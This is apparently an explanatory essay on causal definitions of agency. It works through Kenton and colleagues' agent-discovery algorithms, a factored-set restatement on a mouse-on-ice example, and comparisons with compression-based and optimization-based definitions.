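Hammond and colleagues represent both cases in one graph by adding mechanism variables to an influence diagram, calling the result a mechanised game. Informing the firm about the lottery intervenes on the mechanism of the worker's decision, while sending workers to university in secret intervenes on the decision itself. The modeller labels the decisions and utilities, as in any influence diagram, and also supplies a "rationality relation" for each decision, which specifies the decision rules a player might adopt given the other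 mechanisms. The relation usually allows only best responses, but it can also describe players who settle for a good enough result.

Kenton and colleagues adapted this framework before it appeared in print. They removed the node labels and asked how experiments could restore them. They also replaced the relation, which can allow several decision rules, with an equation that gives only one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also use equations, and let each mechanism range over a set of parameters. They consider this more natural for AI agents whose strategies are neural networks.

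### Does the world come with mechanisms?

The method depends on dividing the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the work on mechanised games, commented on the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues that any physical system would need this division and that the paper gives no way to obtain it. He concluded that there is still no full procedure for identifying agents, and that the clear definition mostly shows how hard the task is.

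Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that repetition provides a natural one. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues describe an algorithm that twice chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. The payout rule affects the first payout, which affects the algorithm's decision rule for the second choice. Leaving the first choice and first payout out of the graph turns this chain into a direct arrow from the payout rule to the decision rule. Merging the mechanisms of the first round with those of the second then gives a mechanised graph with one choice, one payout, and that arrow.

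This derivation requires the algorithm to adapt between rounds and not within them. Another reader of the post by Kenton and colleagues pointed out that agents capable of reflection, including people, can change their policy in response to a single event. An object-level variable then affects a mechanism, which a mechanised structural causal model doesn't allow. The model also describes only what a mouse does once it has fully adapted to the new ice, not how long the mouse takes to learn or what it does in the meantime.

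### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, switches W between two values, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. There is an arrow if it changes for at least one pair of values and one setting of the other variables. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. Given perfect data, it returns the correct graph, even one with cycles, because an arrow from W to V means only that the equation for V depends on W.

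The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test, and seven of them have arrows. Two are the object-level arrows from D to X and from X to U, and three lead from each mechanism to the variable it governs. The last two lead from p and q to the decision rule. With p at 0.75, switching q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the rule from "right" to "left". With q at 0.9, switching p from 0.75 to 0.25 does the same. There is no arrow from D to U, because once the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, its move has no effect on whether it gets the cheese.

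An experimenter who kept p at 0.5 would miss the arrow from the cheese rule, because the moves would be equally good whatever the value of q. The algorithm avoids this by trying every setting of the other variables. It stops with an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, which would happen if a person changed policy in the middle of a run.

### Terminal edges: telling ends from means

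Both the slip rule and the cheese rule affect the mouse's decision rule, but the mouse cares where it lands only because of the cheese. To separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means, Kenton and colleagues use structural mechanism interventions, which set a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For example, setting p to 0.5 makes the mouse equally likely to land on either side whichever way it moves. Setting q to 0.5 likewise makes U independent of X. The experimenter has to cut these links by changing mechanisms so that the mouse can learn that they are gone.

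An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when the experimenter has cut off W's effects on other object-level variables. V's mechanism therefore doesn't respond to W merely as a means to something further on.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism when the experimenter has cut off V's own effects. The response therefore depends on V having effects.

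The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule meets both conditions. U has no effects on other variables in the model, so there is nothing to cut off and the decision rule still responds to q. The experimenter cuts off the effects of D by setting p to 0.5. Both moves then give the mouse a 0.5 chance of getting the cheese whatever q is, so it has no reason to respond to q.

The arrow from the slip rule fails the first condition. The experimenter cuts off the effects of X by setting q to 0.5. Both moves then give a 0.5 chance of cheese whatever p is. The mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese, so it stops responding to the ice.

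A mouse may respond to q even when it has no reason to. For example, it could move optimally but break ties by heading for the side where the cheese usually is. When p is 0.5, both directions are equally good, so this habit decides where the mouse goes, and its decision rule still responds to q. The second condition therefore fails, the arrow from the cheese rule loses its label, and the method finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues need a special assumption about ties to exclude such a mouse.

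### Algorithm 2: from terminal edges to agents

Every terminal edge leads from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, so Algorithm 2 uses these edges to label the utilities and decisions. It labels the remaining object-level variables as chance nodes and drops the mechanisms. For the mouse, this makes D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node. The result is the influence diagram a modeller would have drawn by hand, but here the labels come from experiments. A mouse that moved right under all conditions would behave the same way as this one when p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, but its decision rule would have no incoming arrows, so D would be a chance node.

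The algorithm also groups decisions and utilities into agents. Two nodes belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms. If a second mouse had its own cheese in a separate box, no terminal edge would link the two mice, and the algorithm would identify two agents. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a system makes two decisions in a row, and a human can override each one before it takes effect. A single utility depends on the outcome. The utility's mechanism has terminal edges to both decision rules, so both decisions belong to one agent. The system's first decision rule also depends on how the human overrides that decision, but this edge is not terminal because the override matters only for its effect on the outcome.

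In a chain of three ordinary variables with no arrows between their mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agents and returns the original causal graph. Each arrow is either present or absent, so the output doesn't show degrees of agency. A decision rule that barely responds to a utility's mechanism gets the same label as one that responds strongly.

Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the reverse direction. It takes an influence diagram and uses d-separation to work out which arrows between mechanisms a modeller should expect to find by experiment.

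### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true influence diagram if the following assumptions hold:

1. The decisions and utilities of each agent form one connected group, separate from those of other agents. A decision and a utility count as connected if a chain of object-level arrows leads from one to the other without passing through another utility of the same agent. Two agents that share a utility violate this assumption, as does an agent that benefits only from how others react to its policy.
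2. Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, even in situations that never arise, and continues to do so after any intervention on mechanisms. This implies that agents learn about these interventions.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules and always picks the first.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

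Even the mouse experiment doesn't fully satisfy Assumption 5 if the experimenter can change only p and q. The position copies the move when p is 1 and reverses it when p is 0, but no value of p makes the mouse always land on the left. The experimenter would need something else to do that, such as a steep slope.

The proof that the method finds every decision works much like the mouse example. It starts with a decision D that can be 0 or 1 and a chain of arrows from D to U, one of the agent's utilities. By Assumption 5, the experimenter can make each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that U equals D, and can stop all other variables from depending on D. By Assumption 2, the agent then sets D to 1. If the experimenter reverses the last link, so that U is 0 when D is 1, the agent sets D to 0. Its decision rule therefore responds to the mechanism of U, even with any further effects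 of U cut off. With the effects of D cut off, every decision rule is equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent keeps to one of them. The arrow from the mechanism of U to the decision rule is therefore terminal.

Only a utility variable can have an outgoing terminal edge. Once the experimenter has cut off any other variable's effects, that variable's mechanism makes no difference to any agent's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to respond to it.

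The proof simply appeals to Assumption 4 to show that the method never mistakes another variable for a decision, but this assumption can fail without any sign of it in the data. Suppose that over many runs the weight of the cheese has warped the floor, so it slopes towards the side where the cheese usually is and the mouse tends to slide that way. The slip rule now responds to the cheese rule. If the experimenter makes U independent of X, by putting equal amounts of cheese on both sides or none at all, the floor flattens and the response disappears. The arrow from the cheese rule to the slip rule meets both conditions for a terminal edge, so Algorithm 2 would label the mouse's position as a decision made for the sake of cheese. It would also assign the mouse's move and the floor's slope to a single agent, because terminal edges connect both to the cheese rule.

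Whether this is a mistake depends on what makes something a decision, which the theorem takes as given. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent purely by behaviour, as a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function. They note that every variable is then trivially an agent with a constant utility, since any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are equally good. Describing a variable this way leads to neither false nor useful predictions. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. But a floor so steep that the mouse always slides to the likelier side would still count as a non-trivial agent, because it responds to every cheese rule exactly as a cheese-seeker controlling the mouse's position would.

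Kenton and colleagues consider Assumption 1 the most restrictive and call the others "more benign". Taken literally, Assumption 2 is demanding, since few animals or trained systems always choose optimally, but the method can work without it. Suppose the mouse chooses each move with a probability equal to the chance that the move leads to cheese. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, it moves right only 70% of the time, which is not optimal. When q changes to 0.1, it moves right 30% of the time, so its decision rule responds to the cheese rule. If either p or q is 0.5, it moves right half the time whatever the other is. Changing p and q therefore reveals the same arrows and the same terminal edge as for the optimal mouse.

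Kenton and colleagues also state weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 still finds a decision. The model must include a utility that the decision affects, or at least a variable between the decision and that utility. This variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change mechanisms in ways that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond. Under these conditions, the algorithm can produce false positives.

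The 2022 abstract describes the method as "the first causal discovery algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data". The later journal abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), more carefully refers to discovering the presence of agents and adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### The cost of leaving one out

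Leave-one-out discovery scales badly in noisy systems with many variables. When a reader of the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues asked how much computation it requires, Kenton, who had not considered the question in great detail, replied that the running time probably grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the number of experiments can grow much faster, because ruling out an arrow between two variables requires trying every setting of all the others.

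Suppose each of the mouse's six variables has only two possible values. Each pair requires up to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 comparisons, and the 30 pairs require up to 480. With ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms, the maximum is about 100 million. Many of these comparisons involve a new setting of the mechanisms, and the experimenter has to wait for the agent to adapt each time.

Noise makes this worse, because a single spurious difference is enough to add an arrow. Suppose each comparison has an independent 1% chance of showing a false difference. A pair of variables with no arrow between them then has about a 15% chance of getting one. The mouse example has 23 such pairs, so the experimenter should expect three or four false arrows in a graph with only seven real ones.

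Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out discovery may not be the most efficient procedure. Object-level arrows never form cycles, so a faster standard algorithm for acyclic graphs could find them, and other algorithms could handle the cycles among mechanisms. They warn that faster algorithms usually require stronger assumptions. In the forum discussion, Kenton also suggested coarse-graining to reduce the number of variables. Kenton had no results on its effects, but expected that it would rarely change whether the method finds an agent, though it could change how many it finds.

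A simulation in *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) illustrates how much stronger assumptions can reduce the number of experiments needed. It involves eight players whose best choices depend linearly on one another's choices, and the method has to estimate the strength of each influence. Because the method assumes the linear form, about eight experimental variations of the game were enough to identify all the influences. It then predicted the effect of removing a player with a relative error of 0.04. A method that didn't assume linearity, and instead looked up the most similar past cases, had errors of about 0.8 to 1.0. However, the simulation takes the players as known, so it doesn't test whether such assumptions would help to discover agents.

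Everitt was not very worried about the effort the experiment requires. In the discussion under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt wrote that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that causal inference is unlikely to be automated soon. Everitt thought the work was valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which gives a definite meaning to the claim that a system is an agent.

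## The same mouse written as a factored set

Kenton's method needs an experimenter who can set variables, whereas Garrabrant's needs only frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues have a procedure that turns any causal graph without cycles into a factored space, so we can compare the two methods on the mouse example, which is small enough to convert by hand. They hope that their theory will help to explain agents, but they don't apply the procedure to one.

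### Five factors and 32 outcomes

The procedure gives each variable one factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. In the graph D → X → U, the move D has no causes and gets one factor. The position X gets two, one for each move, and U gets two, one for each position. Each factor answers a question:

1. Which way does the mouse move?
2. Where would it end up if it moved left?
3. Where would it end up if it moved right?
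4. Would it get the cheese if it ended up on the left?
5. Would it get the cheese if it ended up on the right?

Each of the five questions has two possible answers, so there are 2⁵ = 32 outcomes. The answer to question 1 is the value of D, which determines whether question 2 or 3 gives the value of X. X then determines whether question 4 or 5 gives the value of U, so two of the answers make no difference in any given run.

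The history of D is factor 1. The history of X is factors 1, 2 and 3, since each of them matters for some answers to the other two. The history of U is all five factors. D therefore comes strictly before X, and X strictly before U. The order follows the arrows in this way in any graph, because a variable's history consists of its own factors and those of every variable with a chain of arrows leading to it.

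Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that variables in the graph are d-separated given other variables exactly when they are orthogonal given those same variables in the factored space. In the mouse graph, X d-separates D from U, so once we know where the mouse ended up, its move gives no further evidence about the cheese. In the factored space, learning that the mouse ended up on the right leaves 16 outcomes and limits which answers to the first three questions can occur together. For instance, if the mouse moved left, the answer to question 2 must be "right". The history of D given this position is therefore factors 1, 2 and 3. U is now the answer to question 5, so its history is factor 5, and the two histories have no factors in common. If the mouse ended up on the left, factor 4 takes the place of factor 5.

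The translation also preserves probabilities. A distribution over D, X and U fits the graph if and only if some choice of independent probabilities for the five factors produces it. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the answer is "right" with probability 0.75 for question 3 and 0.25 for question 2, and "yes" with probability 0.9 for question 5 and 0.1 for question 4. This choice of probabilities is unique only if every combination of causes sometimes occurs, although Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unique for any distribution. The optimal mouse, for example, never moves left, so question 2 never comes up, and any probability for its answer fits the frequencies equally well.

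In the story, the cheese is in one square, so exactly one of questions 4 and 5 should have the answer "yes". In the factored space, the factors are independent, so both answers are "yes" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and both are "no" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This means that 18% of runs would have cheese on both sides or on neither. An observer who sees only D, X and U couldn't detect this, because each run shows only one of the two answers.

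Three factors would match the story better: the move, whether the mouse slips, and where the cheese is. They give eight outcomes and put D, X and U in the same order, with histories of one, two and three factors. But they require the mouse to be equally likely to slip whichever way it moves, which the graph doesn't require.

### No agent yet

Nothing in the 32 outcomes marks the mouse as an agent. The same factored set could describe a switch that usually trips a relay, which usually lights a lamp.

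Under Kenton's definition, the mouse is an agent if it would move differently when its moves have different effects. In the factored space, q fixes the probabilities of factors 4 and 5, and the mouse's decision rule is the probability of factor 1. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse adapts, which changes the probability of factor 1. This dependence is between probabilities, but a factored set contains only outcomes and allows the probabilities of its factors to vary freely.

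Garrabrant notes something similar about his earlier framework, Cartesian frames, which represents a situation as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state of the environment. A factored set with two factors is in effect such a table, except that it does not record which factor is the agent. For the mouse, the table would have two rows for the moves and 16 columns for the possible combinations of answers to questions 2 to 5. Swapping the rows and columns would make the ice and the cheese the agent and the mouse its environment, but would not change the factored set.

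### Mechanisms as variables

To represent adaptation, p and q have to become variables that distinguish one outcome from another. Imagine many enclosures, each with a mouse that has settled into a decision rule. In each enclosure, the slip rule p is either high (0.75) or low (0.25), and the cheese rule q is either high (0.9) or low (0.1). The best decision rule is "right" exactly when p and q match. Suppose that p is high in 60% of enclosures and that q, independently, is high in 70%:

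| Slip rule p | Cheese rule q | Decision rule | Share of enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | right | 0.42 |
| high | low | left | 0.18 |
| low | high | left | 0.28 |
| low | low | right | 0.12 |

The decision rule is "right" in 70% of the enclosures where p is high and 30% of those where p is low. It is "right" in 60% of the enclosures where q is high and 40% of those where q is low. The decision rule therefore depends on each mechanism, while the mechanisms are independent of each other. Any two of the three variables determine the third, as with the two bits and Equal. An observer who treats the independence of p and q as orthogonality can therefore use the argument from the telegraph example to conclude that both come strictly before the decision rule, whatever hidden factors there may be.

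In this example, an observer can tell which way the influence runs without intervening. They only need to find enclosures that differ and watch each mouse long enough to learn its decision rule. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data and leave it to future work to establish when agents can be discovered from observation alone.

The mouse doesn't have to be optimal. A mouse that goes right 70% of the time when p and q match, and 30% of the time when they don't, also has two decision rules, and they divide the enclosures in the same way as the optimal mouse's rules.

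Equal odds are a problem, however. If p is high in exactly half of the enclosures, the decision rule is "right" half the time whether q is high or low, so it appears to have nothing to do with the cheese. The inference then fails, as it did for the telegraph operator who sent as many 1s as 0s. An experimenter who assigned p at random would probably use equal odds, and so would produce exactly the data from which the order cannot be inferred. (The experimenter would know the order anyway, having set p before the mice adapted.)

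Garrabrant and colleagues remark that independent factors suit the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent, which decision rules violate. In the mouse example, the slip rule and the cheese rule can both be factors, but the decision rule cannot, because it is a function of the other two.

The move, the position and the cheese can be added back in. The mechanised graph of a single mouse has no cycles, so the procedure for graphs applies to it and produces 16 two-valued factors: one each for p and q, four for the decision rule, two for the move, and four each for X and U. An optimal mouse's decision rule and move are deterministic, so six of the factors are unnecessary and the number of outcomes falls from 65,536 to 1,024. In structural time, the cheese rule comes before the move, which comes before U. The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule, which seemed to run backwards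 in the mechanised graph, therefore agrees with this order.

But the decision rule and the move are now the same variable, because if the mouse always follows its rule, grouping the outcomes by rule gives the same groups as grouping them by move. An experimenter can separate the two by turning the mouse around in a single run, which changes the move but not the rule.

### An equality gate

An order in structural time is not enough to identify an agent. An electronic equality gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. If its inputs are p and q, and "right" and "left" stand for 1 and 0, the table of enclosures describes the gate as well as it describes the mouse, and both inputs come before the output. But the mouse responds to p and q because of what its move will achieve, whereas the gate would respond in the same way if its output were connected to nothing.

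The terminal-edge tests of Kenton and colleagues pick up this difference by cutting links. To express them in a factored set, let each mechanism have a third value, "cut", which stands for a probability of 0.5. If either mechanism is cut, the two moves are equally good and the mouse falls back on a fixed default, here "left":

| | q high | q low | q cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p high** | right | left | left |
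| **p low** | left | right | left |
| **p cut** | left | left | left |

The factors are p and q, with three values each, so there are nine outcomes. The history of the decision rule contains both factors.

The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule is terminal, as two tests show. The first test cuts the effects of U, but U has none, so q remains in the decision rule's history and the two are not orthogonal. The second test cuts the effects of the move, which means cutting p. Given that p is cut, the decision rule is always "left", so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to q.

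For the arrow from the slip rule, the first test cuts the effects of the position by cutting q. Given that q is cut, the decision rule is again always "left", so it is orthogonal to p and the arrow fails the test.

In general, an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if these two conditions hold:

- The two mechanisms are not orthogonal, given that the mechanisms of W's direct effects are cut.
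- They are orthogonal, given that the mechanisms of V's direct effects are cut.

This restatement is exact if V's mechanism is a function of the other mechanisms and each of those is a separate factor. A factor belongs to the history of V's mechanism if changing it changes V's mechanism for at least one combination of the remaining factors. Leave-one-out discovery checks this case by case.

Ordinary d-separation cannot express the decision rule's independence from q, because that independence holds only when p is cut. In the causal graph, arrows lead from both p and q to the decision rule, so the rule is not d-separated from q, whether or not p is known. Garrabrant's orthogonality can express it, because it is also defined given a single event. However, the decision rule has to enter the factored set as a plain function of p and q. The general procedure for graphs would instead give the rule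 nine factors of its own, one for each cell of the table. The default would then be only a coincidence of probabilities, and the rule would not be orthogonal to q even when p is cut.

The third value also changes the argument about order. The decision rule and q no longer determine p, because the decision rule is "left" for every p when q is cut. The order still follows if p and q are orthogonal. In any model, changing any one factor in the history of p, with the others fixed, can sometimes change p, say from high to cut. The table's rows for high and cut differ when q is high, and q can be made high without changing p because their histories share no factor. The same change then alters the decision rule, so the factor is also in the decision rule's history. The argument works for any two rows, since no two are the same, and it also works for q.

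### Which mechanism to cut

An ordinary equality gate fails the second test, as does the mouse that breaks ties by heading for the cheese. If the gate treats a cut input as low, then with p cut its output is 1 when q is low and 0 when q is high, so the output is not orthogonal to q.

But an engineer could build a gate whose output is 0 whenever either input is cut. Its table would be the same as the mouse's. If its output affected nothing, there would be nothing to cut in the second test, so the output would still respond to q and the gate would fail. If the output steered a cart across the ice towards the cheese, the gate would pass. The nine outcomes would be the same in both cases.

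The table is also symmetric in p and q, yet only the arrow from q is terminal. This asymmetry comes entirely from the object-level graph D → X → U, in which p governs the position and q governs what follows from it. If q governed the position and p the cheese, the same table would make the arrow from p terminal. Applying the tests therefore requires knowing the object-level graph as well as the factored set of mechanisms.

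A single "cut" value isn't always enough, either. If the modeller left out the position, the move would affect U directly, and the second test would have to cut the cheese rule, whose influence it is supposed to measure. If the cheese rule had only one cut value, it could not vary once cut, and orthogonality would hold trivially. The test would need at least two cut values for the rule, such as cheese on both sides and cheese on neither.

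### Cycles and interventions

The procedure for graphs computes each variable from its causes, so it has nowhere to start if the arrows form a cycle, as they do when agents respond to one another. This problem doesn't arise with a single mouse.

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The first firm's best output is x = (a − y)/2 when the second produces y, and the second firm's best output is y = (b − x)/2 when the first produces x. Lower costs for the first firm raise a, and lower costs for the second raise b. Each firm responds to the other, so a mechanised graph has arrows in both directions between their decision rules. Solving the two equations gives x = (2a − b)/3 and y = (2b − a)/3. If a and b are the factors, x and y both have the full history {a, b}, so they are simultaneous in structural time. But two firms that ignored each other and computed their outputs directly from a and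 b with these formulas would give the same factored set.

An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by holding y fixed and changing b. The first firm would keep x the same if it responds to y, but change x if it responds to b. The factored set has no outcome for this experiment. If a and b can each be 9 or 12, the set has four outcomes, and changing b alone always changes y. The problem is worse when the equations have several solutions or none, because a and b then don't determine what the firms do.

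Interventions are a more general difficulty. Garrabrant suggests representing them by replacing the values of some factors, but this is well defined only for variables that determine the value of every factor in their history, and the mouse's position does not. In the set of 32 outcomes, we can still push the mouse into the right square by changing the answers to questions 2 and 3 to "right". The move stays as it was, and the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.9, as it should under do(X = right). But choosing those factors requires knowing that they came from the position, which is information from the graph. The set of eight outcomes, whose factors are the move, the slip and the location of the cheese, gives D, X and U the same order, but no fixed setting of the slip has the same effect as the push. A mouse that moved left would have to slip, and one that moved right would have to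 not slip.

In the example with nine outcomes, observing that p was cut gave the same result as cutting it, because p and q were separate factors and the decision rule was a function of them. Observation can mislead when variables share a hidden source. Suppose that one breed of mouse always goes right and another always goes left, and that their keepers usually put the cheese on the side the breed prefers. The decision rule and the cheese rule then share a factor, the breed, although no mouse responds to the cheese. An observer who mistook the dependence between the two rules for a response would draw an arrow that an experiment would not find. The second test would at least keep that arrow from counting as terminal, because the dependence would remain with p cut.

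Some other theories include interventions in the basic description. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023) starts from the ordinary distribution of outcomes and the distributions that interventions produce, instead of deriving them from equations. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) applies this approach to outcome sets that combine what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

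## A rock, a thermostat and a frozen policy: which systems count as agents

Kenton and colleagues motivate their definition of agents by comparing a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and the rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The price and the size are both optimal for some outcome, but only the firm is an agent by the adaptation criterion, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

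Suppose each unit costs the firm 2 to make, and it sells 10 − P units at a price of P. Its profit, (P − 2)(10 − P), is highest at a price of 6. If customers become more sensitive to price and buy only 10 − 2P units, the best price falls to 3.50. A firm that had chosen 6 by luck and never reconsidered would now sell nothing.

The rock is a harder case if a stream carries stones of many sizes into the pipe. Small stones wash through, and the first one that is too big gets stuck. A wider pipe would catch a bigger stone, so the size of the blocking stone does respond to the pipe's width. The terminal-edge tests still exclude the stone as an agent because this response doesn't depend on the stone's effect on the flow. If an engineer adds a bypass so that the stone no longer affects the flow, a wider pipe still catches a bigger stone.

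### Thermostats, policies and their makers

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule, "on below 20 degrees", never changes, so it is not an agent. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built a thermostat that switches on above 20 degrees, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

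Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to earn reward, in the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learnt policy, which is usually frozen after training, meaning that it no longer learns. Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse in a corridor where the cheese is always on the left, and it learns to go left. If they then move the cheese to the right, the frozen policy still goes left. If they train the mouse again with the cheese on the right, it learns to go right.

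The two verdicts on each system come from different experiments. To test for adaptation, the experimenter changes a mechanism and waits for the decision rule to settle. To test the thermostat alone, the experimenter alters the heater and leaves the thermostat running. To test the thermostat together with its designers, the experimenter tells them about the altered heater and lets them design a thermostat again. An arrow from the heater's mechanism to the thermostat's rule appears only in the second experiment. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, though they admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient.

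In the discussion under Kenton's forum post, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant decides to fight because it wants to save its queen. Tom Everitt replied that evolution would have given humans a different reflex in a different world, so the decision behind the reflex is evolution's, and that the same is true of the ant's decision to fight. Everitt wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't.

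Without such a notion, the criterion can count anything made for a purpose as an agent. If a plumber had chosen the rock, a wider pipe would have led to a bigger rock, so the rock and the plumber together would pass, but only because of the plumber. Similarly, testing the trained mouse together with its training process would identify cheese as the goal, even though the frozen policy just goes left. So knowing what a training process selects for is not enough to predict what the policy will do in a new corridor.

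A forum reader thought the verdict on frozen policies was too harsh in some cases. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and has learned to walk towards it. When the cheese is moved to the right, the mouse follows it without retraining, and the reader would call it an agent. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, only the mouse's moves have changed, because its decision rule is still "walk towards the cheese". The reader's other example was a language model with fixed weights that notices weaker gravity in a simulated world, reasons about it and moves differently. The reader suggested treating this reasoning as the process that sets the policy, under which the model would count as an agent.

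*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, offers a way to compare these cases on one scale, the speed at which a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. Experimenters can measure this speed by changing mechanisms at different timescales. On this view, the thermostat adapts only as fast as its manufacturer redesigns it, and the mouse that always goes left only as fast as its engineers retrain it.

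### Rival definitions

Dennett's intentional stance treats something as an agent if explaining its behaviour by beliefs and goals is useful. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. It describes a "device" by its output for each input, and an "agent" by a goal and a rate of error in pursuing it. An observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions and updates the odds by Bayes' rule while watching the system.

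The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description came out as far more probable, because a few simple reactions explain the path. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. In another run, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method classed it as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and as a device otherwise.

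Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". They are more willing than Kenton and colleagues to count a frozen policy as an agent. For example, one network in the Go program AlphaGo plays well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. Its goal of winning is simpler to describe than its mechanism, which takes a long list of weights.

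Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. One is that a goal can't shorten the description of a system with very few possible behaviours, such as the mouse on ice. Because the mouse sees nothing before it moves, a device description has one unknown, the probability of moving right. An agent description also has one unknown, the probability of choosing the better side. Orseau and colleagues treat all values of these unknowns as equally likely, so the two descriptions fit any series of moves equally well, and the odds stay even however many moves are observed.

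But the odds do shift if the observer watches the mouse under different conditions. Suppose it makes ten moves in each of the four kinds of enclosure, with p and q high or low, and all 40 moves are optimal. Under the device description, which now has four unknown probabilities, these moves have a probability of 1/11⁴, or 1/14,641. Under the agent description, which still has one unknown, their probability is 1/41, about 357 times higher. The objection therefore applies to watching a system in one unchanging situation, not to compression in general.

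The second objection is that compression uses only what a system actually does, so it can misclassify the rock as an agent. Suppose rocks come in 100 sizes, and the observer considers four possible goals, only one of which calls for this rock's size. The device description gives this size a probability of 1 in 100. Averaged over all error rates, an agent chooses its best option half the time, so the agent description gives this size a probability of about 1 in 8. The odds that the rock is an agent therefore rise from even to about 13 to 1. If the observer instead considers 100 goals, one for each size, the odds stay even. The error therefore depends on which goals the observer thought of in advance.

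*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead looks for "optimizing systems", which tend to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs them on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. A ball in a valley is another. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

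Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint leaves out this division on purpose. A tree, for example, grows towards its full size, but it makes no sense to ask which part of it does the optimising. Flint regards goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems, so the ball can count as an optimising system without counting as an agent. Flint also proposes asking whether a tiny change could redirect the system to a different target, as changing the robot's memory could. Kenton and colleagues don't see how this test would find decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

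Neither Flint nor Orseau and colleagues discuss all four systems, but their definitions suggest the following verdicts:

| System | Adaptation criterion | Compression by a goal | Optimising system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm setting prices | agent | agent, if its market varies enough to show a pattern | yes, if it returns to its best price after a disturbance |
| Rock in a pipe | not an agent | depends on the goals considered | no, because it doesn't return if someone removes it |
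| Thermostat alone | not an agent | borderline | yes, together with its heater and room |
| Frozen policy alone | generally not an agent | agent, if a goal describes it more simply | yes, if it recovers from disturbances |

Of the three criteria, only the adaptation criterion excludes both the thermostat and the frozen policy, because only it depends on what they would do if their actions had different effects.

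### A lookup table that is always right

A lookup table is a harder test of the criterion than the rock, because it can contain the right response to every change. The mouse's table of best moves has nine entries, one for each combination of the slip rule and the cheese rule, which can each be high, low or cut. Someone could build a toy mouse that reads both rules from a display and looks up its move in the table.

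Whether the toy is an agent depends on how the modeller treats the display. If the display is an object-level variable, the toy's decision rule is the whole table. The table never changes, so the toy fails for the same reason as the thermostat. If the modeller leaves the display out of the graph, the decision rule is just the move the toy makes under the current conditions. This rule responds to the ice and the cheese just as the real mouse's rule does, so the toy passes.

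The same ambiguity affects people. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because humans usually adapt when told about a change. But if the modeller treats the message as an object-level variable, a person could also have a single fixed rule for responding to messages. Whether a policy counts as frozen or adaptive depends on which inputs the modeller treats as observations within a run and which as ways of learning that the mechanisms have changed.

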